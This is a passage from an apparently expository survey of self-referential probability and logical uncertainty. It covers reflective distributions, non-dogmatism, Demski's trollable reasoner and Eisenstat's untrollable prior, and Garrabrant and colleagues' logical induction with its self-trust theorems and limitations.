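The drawback is that the theory can hardly reason about the distribution. It cannot even prove that "0=0" has a probability above 1/2, although the distribution assigns probability 1 to that statement. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* acknowledges that this weakens the main use of such a definition for reflective agents. A reply below the post suggests that this does not matter as long as the distribution holds no dogmatic false beliefs about itself, because it could then learn about itself by conditioning. However, it does hold such a belief, because like every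 distribution with probabilistic reflection, it assigns probability 0 to the true statement that it is coherent and reflective. The reply therefore makes the next goal a weaker principle that the distribution could believe about itself.

Benson-Tilsen thought the method should extend to expectation-reflection with certainty, but he did not prove it, and he acknowledged that a step he needed might be false. His existence proof relies on T being true whatever pseudo-expectation Ex stands for, but if a formula replaces the symbol, Ex has only one actual meaning. The formula would have to prevent every stage of T from ruling out finite lists of values, while the axioms of those stages make claims about the formula itself.

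The mixing step causes a further problem, because it needs completions in which refl is true and Ex has prescribed values. The search would therefore have to block proofs that a finite list of values is incompatible with refl. When it found such a proof, it would have to output values that fit the list and also make refl true. Fitting a finite list is easy, but making refl true is harder because it constrains infinitely many values at once.

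### Giving every consistent sentence a chance

Non-dogmatism requires a positive probability for every sentence that the axioms do not refute. A distribution that is certain of refl cannot fully satisfy this, because it must give "not refl" probability 0. T does not refute "not refl", since T is also true when Ex stands for an expectation that is not reflective. We can at most ask the distribution to give a positive probability to every sentence consistent with T and refl together.

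Mixing 1% of a distribution that gives every consistent sentence a positive probability into a reflective distribution makes the result open-minded, but it may no longer be exactly reflective. If the added distribution's average value for Ex(X) is 0.3 above its actual expectation of X, the mixture's will be 0.003 too high.

Mixing reflective distributions with each other does not cause this problem. Suppose one gives φ a probability of 0.2 and another gives it 0.6. Their equal mixture gives φ a probability of 0.4, and its expected value for Pr(φ) is also 0.4. If both distributions are certain of refl, so is the mixture. If both satisfied probabilistic reflection, however, their mixture would not, because it would be certain that Pr(φ) is not near 0.4.

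Therefore, for each consistent sentence φ, we need only one reflective distribution that gives φ positive probability. We can then list these distributions and mix them with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

We can get them with a small change to Benson-Tilsen's proof. Let M be any completion of T that contains φ. When we require G to expect Ex to behave like F, we can also require G to give M a weight of at least 1/4. The values that the other completions give to Ex then have to balance the values that M gives to it.

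Suppose X has code 1 and lies between 0 and 1, so T allows Ex(X) to be anything from −2 to 3. In the worst case, F(X) is 0 and M sets Ex(X) to 3. If M has weight ¼, we can put the remaining ¾ on a completion where Ex(X) is −1, which is within the limits, because ¼ × 3 + ¾ × (−1) = 0. Variables with higher codes have looser limits, which leave more room for the balancing values. The values of Ex in M are additive, so the balancing values are too, and they form a pseudo-expectation. Kakutani's theorem then gives a reflective distribution in which M has weight at least ¼, so φ has probability at least ¼.

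M may contain false arithmetical sentences, such as "T is inconsistent". The argument still works, because it uses only M's values of Ex for the actual bounded variables of T.

To make refl certain as well, we choose an M that contains both φ and refl. Let H be the reflective expectation nearest to F, and let d be the distance between them. We balance M with another completion so that the average value of Ex matches H. Refl holds in that completion too, because subtracting a multiple of one reflective function from another leaves a reflective function. We give this pair a total weight of 1 − d and use the remaining d to correct the difference between H and F, as in the original proof. The mixture gives refl a probability of at least 1 − d and M a weight of at least (1 − d)/4, and d is 0 at the fixed point.

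The same argument proves uniform non-dogmatism for theories that extend T and refl. If such a theory is consistent, some completion M contains all its axioms, so a weight of 1/4 on M gives the whole theory a probability of at least 1/4. Only countably many theories have axioms that a program can list, so one mixture can cover them all.

This is consistent with Cieśliński and colleagues' finding that open-mindedness cannot be an axiom, because the distribution here need not be certain that it is open-minded.

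### Generalising from every instance

No arithmetically definable coherent distribution satisfies the Gaifman condition, whether or not it is reflective, because the condition forces a coherent distribution to agree with arithmetical truth. Mercier and colleagues extend this result to languages with additional symbols, such as Ex.

This leaves distributions that no formula defines. Campbell-Moore remarks that the Gaifman condition has proved challenging in earlier work on self-referential probability. In 1985 the philosopher Vann McGee showed that several plausible principles about truth lead to a related problem, ω-inconsistency. A theory is ω-inconsistent if it proves F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on, but also proves that F fails for some number. We can adapt McGee's self-referential sentence to show that no coherent distribution, definable or not, can satisfy expectation-reflection and the Gaifman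 condition while being certain that Pr is coherent.

Let S₀ be a sentence, let S₁ be "Pr(S₀) = 1", let S₂ be "Pr(S₁) = 1", and so on. The coding trick lets us choose S₀ to be equivalent to "at least one of S₁, S₂, S₃, … is false". Let U be the sentence "S₁, S₂, S₃, … are all true", which is equivalent to the negation of S₀. Let Aₙ be the conjunction of S₁ to Sₙ.

We can first show that P(U) = 0. In a completion where U is true, Pr gives probability 1 to every sentence in the sequence, including S₀. If Pr is coherent, then Pr(Aₙ) = 1 and Pr(U) = 0, so Pr(Aₙ) is greater than Pr(U) by 1. In every other completion, Pr(Aₙ) is at least Pr(U), because U implies Aₙ. The average of Pr(Aₙ) − Pr(U) is therefore at least P(U). By expectation-reflection, this average equals P(Aₙ) − P(U), so

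P(Aₙ) − P(U) ≥ P(U) for every n.

Under the Gaifman condition, the left-hand side approaches 0 as n grows. So P(U) = 0 and P(S₀) = 1.

But the same assumptions imply that P(U) = 1. Since P(S₀) = 1 and P assigns probability 1 to Pr(S₀) being at most 1, it must also assign probability 1 to Pr(S₀) being above 0.9, above 0.99 and so on. By the Gaifman condition, S₁, the sentence that Pr(S₀) is exactly 1, then has probability 1. The same reasoning gives probability 1 to S₂, S₃ and so on. Every Aₙ therefore has probability 1, and by the Gaifman condition so does U, which is a contradiction.

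Benson-Tilsen's theorem can provide a distribution that assigns probability 1 to its own coherence, so we cannot add the Gaifman condition to that version. If the distribution assigns its own coherence a probability below 1, Pr(Aₙ) may be less than Pr(U) in some completions, and the argument fails. It is then an open question whether the remaining requirements can hold together.

### Misleading a reasoner with true proofs

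A coherent distribution over T already assigns probability 1 to every theorem of T, so conditioning on a proved sentence doesn't change it. To model learning from proofs, we can use a computable distribution that respects only propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not". An algorithm can check this kind of consistency with truth tables. When the reasoner sees a proof of a sentence, it conditions on that sentence.

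In *All Mathematicians are Trollable* (2016), Abram Demski showed that someone who chooses which proofs to reveal can manipulate such a reasoner without showing it anything false. He calls this person a troll.

Let x be a sentence that PA neither proves nor refutes, and suppose the reasoner gives it probability 0.5. The troll finds a theorem t that the reasoner thinks unlikely if x is true, say P(t given x) = 0.4. Since t is a theorem, "x implies t" is a theorem too, and the troll reveals only a proof of this implication.

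| Possibility | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| x and t | 0.2 | 0.2/0.7 ≈ 0.29 |
| x and not t | 0.3 | 0 |
| not x | 0.5 | 0.5/0.7 ≈ 0.71 |

The proof has reduced the probability of x from 50% to about 29%. People may respond to proofs in a similar way. The axiom of choice, a principle of set theory, implies the Banach–Tarski theorem, which says that one can divide a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. Someone who finds that conclusion incredible may become less confident in the axiom.

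The troll can always find a theorem t for which P(t given x) is at most 1/2. Otherwise, every theorem would have a conditional probability above 1/2, and every refutable sentence would have one below 1/2. Comparing these probabilities with 1/2 would then separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones, which no algorithm can do. (This assumes that the program outputs exact fractions. If it gives only approximations, the troll may have to settle for a value slightly above 1/2.)

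Each round therefore at least halves the odds of x. Ten rounds take even odds below 1 in 1,000. To raise the probability, the troll does the same with "not x". By alternating, the troll can push the probability close to 0 and close to 1 repeatedly, so it never converges. The only other assumption is that no theorem starts with probability 0, so the reasoner can always condition on what it sees. Demski credits this version of the proof mainly to Scott Garrabrant.

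Sentences that PA can settle are also vulnerable until the reasoner sees a proof or disproof. The reasoner could therefore become almost certain of a conjecture shortly before someone refutes it.

Demski had hoped to avoid such problems by conditioning on "t is provable" instead of on t. He argued that an agent planning ahead would want to respond to proofs in this way. But he found that a troll could still manipulate the probabilities of many sentences. In *Questioning GLS-Coherence*, he later called the assumptions behind conditioning on provability highly questionable. Garrabrant's version of the theorem does not depend on those assumptions.

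A reasoner may face this danger even without a troll, because it has to look for proofs in some order, and an unlucky order could mislead it just as a troll would. Demski's main worry was that such mathematicians might be trolling themselves in this way.

### Taking the source of the proofs into account

The reasoner's beliefs are unbiased in one respect. Its successive probabilities for a sentence form a martingale, which is a sequence of random quantities whose expected next value always equals the present one. Suppose the reasoner in the example had asked whether "x implies t" is true. It would have given probability 0.7 to the answer "yes", which would lower the probability of x to 2/7, and 0.3 to the answer "no", which would make x certain. The average is 0.7 × 2/7 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.5, its present probability for x.

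But the troll raises the question only because the answer is yes. In a discussion at MIRI, someone compared this to drawing conclusions about a ball pit from a few balls. The right conclusion depends on whether somebody picked the balls at random or selected them deliberately. So a reasoner needs probabilities for what it will be shown as well as for what is true.

Eisenstat found a prior that has both, and Demski presented it in *An Untrollable Mathematician* (2018). It adapts Demski's earlier prior, which draws a random sequence of sentences, but it discards a sentence only if it contradicts the earlier ones by propositional logic alone. It draws the sentences from a probability distribution μ that gives every sentence a positive probability.

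Eisenstat's idea was to treat the sequence as the order in which the reasoner sees proofs. If the fifth proof is of "x implies t", the reasoner conditions on that sentence being the fifth one drawn, not merely on its being true.

The probabilities now form a martingale over the whole sequence, meaning that the present probability of x equals the average of its probabilities after each possible next announcement, weighted by how likely the reasoner thinks that announcement is. A theorem of Joseph Doob implies that a martingale with values between 0 and 1 converges with probability 1, so the reasoner expects its opinions to settle.

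This alone would not protect it, because a troll does not draw sentences at random and could choose one of the exceptional sequences. It is protected because x itself could be the next sentence drawn. As long as the announcements have not settled x, its probability is at least μ(x) and, by the same reasoning, at most 1 − μ(not x). Suppose μ gives x and "not x" a chance of 5% each. A troll can reveal that x implies many unlikely theorems, and each implication adds another way for a later draw to refute x. But until x is settled, x and "not x" each have at least a 5% chance of being drawn next, so the probability of x stays between 5% and 95%.

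The reasoner's probability for x also converges, whatever order the proofs arrive in. Some finite set of sentences contains x and has a total chance of more than 99.75% under μ. The chance of drawing x before any sentence outside the set is then at least 0.05/(0.05 + 0.0025), or about 95%, so the process will very probably settle x using only sentences in the set. There are only finitely many logical relations among these sentences, so the reasoner eventually sees all those that will ever be revealed. After that, later proofs can hardly affect its probability for x. A large enough set makes the remaining effect as small as we like.

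The limit depends only on which sentences the reasoner eventually sees, not on their order. If it eventually sees every theorem of PA, its probabilities converge to a coherent distribution over PA. At every finite stage, an algorithm can compute the reasoner's probabilities to any precision.

### What the untrollable prior gives up

Readers of *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*, Demski's hand-drawn explanation of the result, pointed out that a troll can still cause large swings within the limits. The chances under μ add up to 1, so at most 20 sentences can have a chance of 5% or more, and for all but finitely many sentences the limits are extremely close to 0 and 1. The reasoner's opinion of a long conjecture may therefore depend more on the choice of proofs so far than on the conjecture itself, even though the opinion will eventually settle.

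The prior also assumes a fixed selection process. After a hundred misleading proofs, the reasoner still expects the next sentence to come from μ, and never concludes that somebody is choosing the proofs. A better reasoner would notice the pattern and discount the evidence. The reasoner with this prior also expects every sentence to be settled eventually, although PA's theorems leave many undecided.

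The prior also does not solve the problem of expectation-reflection. The martingale property resembles expectation-reflection, but it concerns the reasoner's next belief instead of its present one, and it averages over possible announcements. Expectation-reflection concerns sentences that mention the reasoner's own probabilities, and the prior initially treats these like any other sentences. Because the prior's probabilities are computable, PA can prove close bounds on any of them at a given stage, and the reasoner can learn these bounds from proofs, but by then it may have changed its probabilities again. No known result shows whether the limit of such a prior can be expectation-reflective.

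Conditioning an exactly reflective distribution does not work either. Suppose the distribution assigns probability 0.5 to a coin landing heads and probability 1 to the statement that Pr(heads) = 0.5. After conditioning on heads, the probability of heads is 1, but the expected value of Pr(heads) is still 0.5, because Pr still refers to the distribution before conditioning. To restore reflection, one would have to redefine Pr after each observation and show that the principle holds again for every quantity, which the existence theorem does not do.

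## How close does logical induction come?

Logical induction combines learning from proofs with self-knowledge by requiring less precision. A logical inductor's probabilities change from day to day, and its estimates of them may be wrong on any particular day, but the errors shrink towards zero in the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues derive this self-knowledge from a market in which programs bet on mathematical sentences and no fast program can make unlimited money.

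### Sentences as shares

On each day n = 1, 2, 3, …, the market gives each sentence φ a price Pₙ(φ) between $0 and $1, which a program calculates from n and φ. A share in φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if φ is false, so a price of 75 cents stands for a probability of 75%. Traders can buy or sell any number of shares at the day's prices.

A separate program, the deductive process, publishes theorems. On day n it might publish every theorem of PA that has a proof of at most n symbols. Many short theorems have very long proofs, so they appear long after traders can first bet on them. The prices are useful if they are accurate in the meantime.

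Traders may hold shares in sentences that nobody has settled, so the value of their holdings depends on which world we consider. A world is an assignment of true or false to every sentence. On day n, a world is still possible if it obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and makes every theorem published so far true. At first, the possible worlds include some in which 1+1=2 is false. New theorems rule out more worlds, and the ones that are never ruled out are the completions of PA.

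A trader is also a program. Given n, it has to produce a strategy for day n in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. The strategy is a formula that turns the prices up to and including day n into an order to buy or sell shares. The formula has to be continuous, so a tiny change in a price changes the order only slightly.

A trader's net worth is its cash, which may be negative, plus the value of its shares, which can differ between possible worlds. A trader exploits the market if its net worth, taken over every day and every world still possible on that day, is bounded below but not above. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no polynomial-time trader exploits it.

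### A trade in numbers

A trader can make a safe profit even on sentences that no proof will settle. Let C again be "PA is consistent" and D be "PA with C added as an axiom is consistent". PA can prove neither C nor "not D". But D implies C, so PA proves "C or not D". Suppose C costs 20 cents and "not D" costs 30 cents, prices that Garrabrant and colleagues use in a similar example. A trader buys ten shares of each for $5.

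| World | Value of the shares | Net worth |
|---|---|---|
| C false, D true | $0 | −$5 |
| C true, D true | $10 | +$5 |
| C false, D false | $10 | +$5 |
| C true, D false | $20 | +$15 |

Until the deductive process publishes "C or not D", the world in the top row is possible and the trader may be $5 down. Publication eliminates that world, so the trader is at least $5 up in every remaining world, even though PA will never settle either C or D. If the prices stay the same, the trader can repeat the purchase every day and exploit the market. In a logical inductor, the limiting prices of C and "not D" must therefore add up to at least $1.

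### Finding prices that no trader can exploit

Setting the prices looks circular, because the traders' orders depend on the prices and safe prices depend on the orders. The algorithm must also guard against infinitely many traders, which it does by pooling them into a single fund.

The algorithm first needs a list of the traders. No algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary program always runs in polynomial time, so the list pairs every program with every polynomial time limit, and the algorithm stops a program that reaches its limit. Every polynomial-time trader appears somewhere on this list.

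Some of these traders have no limit on their losses. One might lose $10, bet $100 to win it back, then bet $1,000, and its losses could exceed the combined gains of all the others. The algorithm therefore runs each trader with a budget of $1, again with a budget of $2, and so on, and scales down any order that could take the trader's losses past its budget. A trader that exploits the market has limited losses, so a large enough budget leaves its orders unchanged.

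The fund multiplies the orders of trader number k with budget b by 2^(−k−b) and adds them together. It can lose at most $2, the sum of b × 2^(−k−b) over all k and b. If any trader exploited the market, its scaled-down gains would still grow without limit and outweigh that $2, so the fund would exploit the market too. So it is enough to find prices that the fund cannot exploit.

To find them, we can imagine adjusting each price by adding the number of shares the fund would buy at the current prices, or subtracting the number it would sell, and keeping the result between $0 and $1. This adjustment is continuous because the strategies are. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which Kakutani's theorem generalises, guarantees that the adjustment leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices the fund makes no trades, except perhaps to buy at $1 or sell at $0, and neither can bring a profit.

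For example, suppose the fund contains only two traders, who trade in a single sentence. One orders 3 × (0.7 − price) shares and the other orders 0.3 − price, where a negative order is a sale. Their combined order is 2.4 − 4 × price, which is zero when the price is 60 cents. At that price, the first trader buys 0.3 shares and the second sells 0.3. The price lies between the values the two traders act on, 0.7 and 0.3, but closer to 0.7 because the first trader orders three times as many shares for the same gap between value and price.

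The exact fixed point may include prices that aren't fractions, so the algorithm searches through lists of fractions until it finds prices at which the fund's orders for day n gain at most 2^(−n) dollars in any world. The fund's total gains then stay below ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1 dollar, so neither the fund nor any trader exploits the market.

Requiring traders' strategies to be continuous keeps self-referential sentences from breaking this construction. For example, a sentence might be true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader that could buy it below 50 cents and sell it otherwise would trade at every price. But a continuous strategy that buys at some prices and sells at others must do neither at some price in between. Probabilistic reflection avoided the same problem by using open intervals.

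### From betting to learning

The proof of each main theorem describes a trader that would exploit any market without the property the theorem establishes. For example, the price of each sentence must converge. If it kept moving from below 40 cents to above 60 cents and back, a trader could repeatedly buy one share when the price was low and sell it when the price was high, making at least 20 cents each time without risking more than the price of one share.

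This argument works for any computable order in which the theorems appear. Demski's troll therefore can't cause endless swings in a logical inductor, as it can in a reasoner that conditions on each proof it sees, although a troll could still cause any finite number of swings.

The limiting prices P∞ form a coherent distribution. Many other methods also achieve coherence in the limit, and Garrabrant and colleagues think the main advantage of logical induction is how it behaves before the limit. A sequence of sentences is easily listed if a program can write down the nth one in polynomial time. If PA proves every sentence in such a sequence, then Pₙ(φₙ) tends to 1, however long the proofs are. Otherwise a trader could repeatedly buy one share in an underpriced sentence, wait for its proof, and buy another.

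Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but Peano arithmetic has no general proof of this, and running the program on input n takes 2ⁿ days. For all large enough n, a logical inductor's price for "the output for n is 0, 1 or 2" will be close to $1 by day n, long before the run finishes. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of the earlier ones.

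### What today's prices imply about today's prices

PA can describe any computer program, including the one that calculates the prices, so the market also has prices for sentences about its own prices. The theorems on self-knowledge assume that the theory behind the deductive process is consistent and, like PA, can represent computable functions. They also assume that the sentences φₙ and the quantities Xₙ, which lie between 0 and 1, are easily listed. The market's expectation of X on day n, written Eₙ(X), is the average of its prices that day for the n sentences "X > 0", "X > 1/n", …, "X > (n−1)/n".

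In the table, ≈ means the difference between the two sides tends to 0 as n grows, and quotation marks show that the market is pricing a description of a number. Day m is a later day that depends on n.

| Theorem | Statement |
|---|---|
| Introspection | The price of "aₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < bₙ" is close to 1 when this is true by a small margin and close to 0 when it is false by a small margin |
| Paradox resistance | If Gₙ is provably equivalent to "Pₙ(Gₙ) < p", then Pₙ(Gₙ) tends to p |
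| Expectations of probabilities | Pₙ(φₙ) ≈ Eₙ("Pₙ(φₙ)") |
| Iterated expectations | Eₙ(Xₙ) ≈ Eₙ("Eₙ(Xₙ)") |
| Expected future expectations | Eₙ(Xₙ) ≈ Eₙ("Eₘ(Xₙ)") |
| No expected net update | Pₙ(φₙ) ≈ Eₙ("Pₘ(φₙ)") |
| Self-trust | Supposing that Pₘ(φₙ) will be above pₙ, the probability of φₙ today is at least about pₙ |

In the introspection theorem, the bounds aₙ and bₙ may depend continuously on the prices. The margin can be any easily listed sequence of positive fractions that tends to 0, and the errors in the prices then also tend to 0. For example, if Pₙ(φₙ) stays at 0.73, the price of "0.72 < Pₙ(φₙ) < 0.74" tends to $1. The theorem doesn't cover cases where Pₙ(φₙ) is within the margin of a bound. It is closer to probabilistic reflection, which also concerns intervals, than to the weaker principle about averages.

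Paradox resistance holds for every fraction p strictly between 0 and 1. If the price of Gₙ were below p by some fixed amount on infinitely many days, Gₙ would be true on those days, and a trader could profit by repeatedly buying shares that turned out to be worth $1. If the price were above p by some fixed amount on infinitely many days, Gₙ would be false on those days, and a trader could profit by selling.

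The price is therefore forced towards p. With p = 0.8, it gets so close to 80 cents that no trader can predict which side it will fall on. The share of true sentences among G₁, …, Gₙ also keeps returning arbitrarily close to 80%. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a friend with a very precise brain scanner, who asks how sure you are that you will be less than 80% sure of this very claim at 10 o'clock tomorrow. Confidence in the claim makes it false and doubt makes it true, which pushes your confidence towards 80%.

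### Why iterated expectations hold

Iterated expectations is the daily, approximate version of expectation-reflection. We can see why it holds by considering a trade based only on the day's prices.

Suppose the market's expectation of X on day 100 is 0.40, but its expectation of "E₁₀₀(X)" is only 0.30. The trader buys one hundredth of a share in each of the sentences "E₁₀₀(X) > 0", "E₁₀₀(X) > 0.01", …, "E₁₀₀(X) > 0.99". The bundle costs 30 cents, by the definition of expectation. Since E₁₀₀(X) is 0.40, the first 40 sentences are true and the other 60 are false, so the bundle is worth 40 cents. The calculation of the prices can be checked in PA, so the deductive process eventually settles all 100 sentences and the trader has made 10 cents. If the bundle had cost 50 cents, the trader could have made 10 cents by selling it.

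In general, the bundle for day n is worth Eₙ(X) rounded up to a multiple of 1/n, and the rounding error goes to zero as n grows. If the two expectations differed by more than some fixed amount on infinitely many days, a trader could make this trade, wait for the deductive process to settle it, and then repeat it at the next opportunity. The trader would never have more than one bundle at risk, and its profits would grow without limit.

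A real trader has to buy a little when the gap is small and more when it is large, because its strategy must be continuous. Both expectations are averages of the day's prices, so a continuous formula can compare them. The trader can also write out the n orders in polynomial time, even if the market's prices take far longer to calculate, because the orders only refer to the prices.

### Trusting later prices

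The theorems about a later day m need a different trade. Suppose that on day 100 the market's expectation of X is 0.40, but its expectation of "E₂₀₀(X)" is 0.30. The trader sells a bundle on X for 40 cents and buys a bundle on "E₂₀₀(X)" for 30 cents, which leaves it with 10 cents. If the market's expectation of X on day 200 is 0.55, the trader buys back the bundle on X for about 55 cents, and its other bundle is worth about 55 cents. These amounts cancel out whatever the day-200 expectation is, so the trader keeps the 10 cents.

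This works only if the trader knows on day 200 which earlier trade to close. The theorems therefore require that m be later than n and that a program can calculate m from n in time polynomial in m. The program may take a very long time to find m as long as m is correspondingly distant.

The trade closely resembles the Dutch book against Ann, but this trader does not need to know the later price in advance, because its bundle on that price pays out whatever the price turns out to be.

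The properties called "expected future expectations" and "no expected net update" correspond to van Fraassen's expectation version of Reflection. Self-trust is closer to the conditional version. Even if a logical inductor now gives φ a low probability, its probability for φ conditional on φ's later price being above 95 cents is about 95% or more. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove an equality for quantities: conditional on the market later expecting a bundle of goods to be worth more than 70 cents, today's expectation of the bundle's value approximately equals today's expectation of that later estimate.

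These conditional statements need fuzzy boundaries. Let φₙ be true exactly when its own price on day m is below 50 cents. If we suppose that this price is 50 cents or more, φₙ is certainly false, so its probability should be 0, not 50%. If we suppose only that the price will be extremely close to 50 cents, the probability of φₙ is about 50%. The self-trust theorem avoids the sharp boundary by using a weight that is 0 when the later price is at most pₙ, 1 when it exceeds pₙ by more than a small margin, and rises steadily in between. Today's expectation of the product of this weight and φₙ's truth value (1 if true, 0 if false) is at least pₙ times the expected weight, apart from an error that tends to 0.

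Ulysses had good reason to distrust his later opinions, but this problem cannot persist indefinitely for a logical inductor. If a market's prices were wrong in some easily recognised way on infinitely many days, traders could exploit it, so it would not be a logical inductor. The logical induction criterion therefore serves the same purpose as Briggs's condition that people be certain they will respond properly to evidence.

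Iterated expectations matter to an agent when it relies on an exact copy of itself, and the theorems about later prices matter when it decides how long to think. A logical inductor meets both needs in the long run, but the theorems about later prices do not establish how far a later price will be from the truth.

### What can go wrong on a given day

Exact expectation-reflection requires two numbers to be equal for every quantity at once. The iterated expectations theorem applies to one sequence of quantities at a time and guarantees only that the difference between the two numbers tends to 0. It sets no limit on how long this takes for each sequence.

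No theorem of this kind restricts what happens on day 23. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days always leaves a logical inductor. We could set the prices on day 23 so that the expectation of X is 0.4 but every sentence about that expectation costs nothing. The market would then have an expectation of 0 for its own expectation of X. (If we set every price on day 23 to $0, all expectations would be 0 and expectation-reflection would hold exactly. So the principle is no sign of sensible beliefs on its own.)

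The algorithm described above violates exact reflection on every sufficiently late day, because each day it gives a positive price to only finitely many sentences. We can list the number 1, today's expectation of 1, today's expectation of that expectation, and so on. On late days the market's expectation of 1 is close to 1, so it is positive. But each step of the list involves new and longer sentences, so eventually all of them have price 0 and the expectation is 0 too. Some quantity in the list therefore has a positive expectation, while the expectation of that expectation is 0.

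The theorem still applies to every fixed step of the list, and the place where reflection fails has to move further out as the days pass. An agent that only needs to know its expectations a few levels deep would eventually have no trouble, though, as before, we can't tell when that would be.

### What the limit believes about itself

The limit P∞ is a coherent distribution with limit-computable probabilities, so it is the natural part of logical induction to compare with Benson-Tilsen's reflective distributions. The theorems in the table, however, describe daily prices for sentences about daily prices, not the probabilities P∞ assigns to sentences about P∞ itself.

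P∞ assigns probability 1 to the correct value of each day's prices, because PA can check any finite calculation. So for every ordinary day m, the limiting expectation of "Eₘ(X)" is Eₘ(X), and these numbers converge to the limiting expectation of X. The limiting expectation of "E∞(X)" may still differ from that of X, because some completions of PA contain days whose numbers are greater than every ordinary number. In such a completion, the limit of the prices depends on those extra days, and PA may not be able to prove that their prices resemble the ordinary ones.

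P∞ is non-dogmatic, meaning that it gives a positive probability to every sentence that PA does not refute and a probability below 1 to every sentence that PA does not prove. PA refutes no true sentence of arithmetic, and a formula of arithmetic can define P∞, so P∞ gives a positive probability to every true statement about itself that arithmetic can express. One such statement is that P∞ is coherent over PA, but its probability must also be below 1. The statement implies that PA is consistent, since a contradiction provable in PA would need both probability 1 and probability 0. PA cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove that P∞ is coherent.

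The same property prevents P∞ from satisfying probabilistic reflection. A coherent distribution that satisfies this principle must give probability 0 to R, the statement that it is coherent and reflective. But if P∞ satisfied the principle, R would be true of P∞, so P∞ would have to give R a positive probability. The limit of the daily prices therefore does not satisfy probabilistic reflection, although the daily prices themselves come close.

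Whether P∞ satisfies expectation-reflection depends on the formula that defines it. Suppose Pr(φ) is a formula for the limiting price of φ. We can make one version whose value is 0 if PA is inconsistent and another whose value is 1 in that case. PA is consistent, so both versions still define the limiting price correctly. But P∞ gives a positive probability to PA being inconsistent, so its expected values for the two versions differ by that probability, and at most one can equal P∞(φ). Expectation-reflection therefore can't hold for every correct definition of P∞. The results above leave open whether it holds for the most direct definition, as the limit of the daily prices.

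### The scorecard

Logical inductors meet twelve of the seventeen desiderata, but usually in a qualified form.

| Desideratum | Met? | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Computable approximability | Yes | No algorithm can say how quickly prices converge |
| Coherence in the limit | Yes | Individual days may be incoherent |
| Approximate coherence | Yes | Covers relations between sentences that a program can list in polynomial time |
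| Statistical patterns | Yes | Applies when no method available to traders predicts the truth values better |
| Calibration | Yes | If the frequency of truth never settles, calibration holds only from time to time |
| Non-dogmatism | Yes | Applies to the limit, so a daily price may be $0 or $1 without proof |
| Uniform non-dogmatism | Yes | Applies to the limit |
| Universal inductivity | Yes | Applies to the limit |
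| Approximate Bayesianism | Yes | Conditional prices need a cap at $1 |
| Introspection | Yes | Concerns daily prices, with a shrinking margin of error |
| Self-trust | Yes | Holds in the long run, with fuzzy boundaries |
| Approximate inexploitability | Yes | Covers polynomial-time traders and allows any finite loss |
| Gaifman inductivity | No | Impossible alongside computable approximability and coherence in the limit |
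| Efficiency | No | The algorithm is far too slow to use |
| Decision rationality | No | The algorithm does not choose what to think about |
| Counterpossible questions | Unclear | Conditional prices give some answers |
| Use of old evidence | Unclear | |

Logical induction satisfies approximate Bayesianism more fully than the cap suggests. Conditioning all the prices of a logical inductor on a sentence gives a logical inductor for the theory with that sentence added as an axiom. One could even start with no mathematical axioms and condition on a few more of PA's axioms each day.

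A false sentence can have a positive price until somebody refutes it, and until then conditional prices give some answer to the counterpossible question of what would follow if it were true. Once its price is $0, the definition makes every price conditional on it $1, as in the classical rule that anything follows from a contradiction.

Garrabrant and colleagues offer a partial substitute for Gaifman inductivity. For any computable function f, the price on day n of "PA has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) or fewer symbols" tends to $1, even if f grows extremely fast. The price of "PA is consistent" still stays below $1. Similarly, if a program never halts but PA cannot prove this, the price on day n of "the program halts within f(n) steps" tends to $0. This seems to be enough confidence in a generalisation for most practical purposes.

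### How serious are the drawbacks?

Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the convergence bounds are poor, and they prove that no algorithm can supply good ones for every sentence. Suppose an algorithm could calculate, for each sentence φ and each ε > 0, a day after which the price of φ must be above 1 − ε if PA proves φ. We could then search for a proof of φ while checking, for smaller and smaller ε, whether the price is ever 1 − ε or lower after the corresponding day. If PA proves φ, the search for a proof succeeds. If PA doesn't prove φ, non-dogmatism keeps the limiting price below 1, so the search for a low price succeeds for some ε. We could therefore decide which sentences PA proves, which no algorithm can do.

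The argument uses only the facts that a program calculates the prices and that no unproved sentence has a limiting price of 1. Any rival method with these two properties has the same problem, so the argument is not a reason to prefer such a rival. It also does not rule out useful bounds for restricted kinds of sentences. But Mercier and colleagues' complaint about limit-computable probabilities still applies to today's price for a conjecture.

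Running time is also a problem. If the fund's orders involve 100 unrelated sentences, the algorithm may have to check the fund's possible gains under 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) assignments of true and false for every list of prices it tries. A useful trader far down the list of traders also starts with a tiny share of the fund, and may have little influence until it has made large gains.

Garrabrant and colleagues reply that they chose their definitions to make the theory clear rather than the algorithm fast. The polynomial-time limit on traders is not essential, and a market that only has to withstand traders running in about n² time would be faster but would detect fewer patterns. They describe the present algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They also point out that practical machine learning commonly combines many predictors and gives more influence to those that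 have done well. The general approach may therefore be more practical than this algorithm.

No theorem about logical induction constrains a single price on a single day, so someone who has to bet on one digit of π this afternoon has no guarantee of a sensible price. But one sentence usually belongs to many sequences. "The output for 32 is 17" belongs to one sequence that varies the input and another that varies the output, and a logical inductor's prices eventually fit the patterns in both. That makes a sensible price for the sentence more likely, but each guarantee holds only from some unknown day onward, which may come after day 32 or after the bet.

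The same gap matters for agents that read one another's code. In September 2026, Levine proposed logical induction as one source of the graded confidence that FairBot lacks. An agent could use the price of "the opponent cooperates" as its confidence and update it as theorems appear. Theorems support this approach for a long series of opponents with a recognisable pattern, but for a single encounter the price is at best an informed guess.

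In their 2017 paper, Garrabrant and colleagues also concede that the way the algorithm updates its beliefs is "not very transparent". When Yitang Zhang's theorem about prime gaps appears, the price of the twin prime conjecture may rise, but only because the theorem has changed the holdings and orders of a vast pool of traders. Eisenstat's untrollable prior is easier to follow, because each proof changes its probabilities by conditioning, but it learns fewer patterns. A method whose updates were easy to explain and that learned as well as a market would improve on both.

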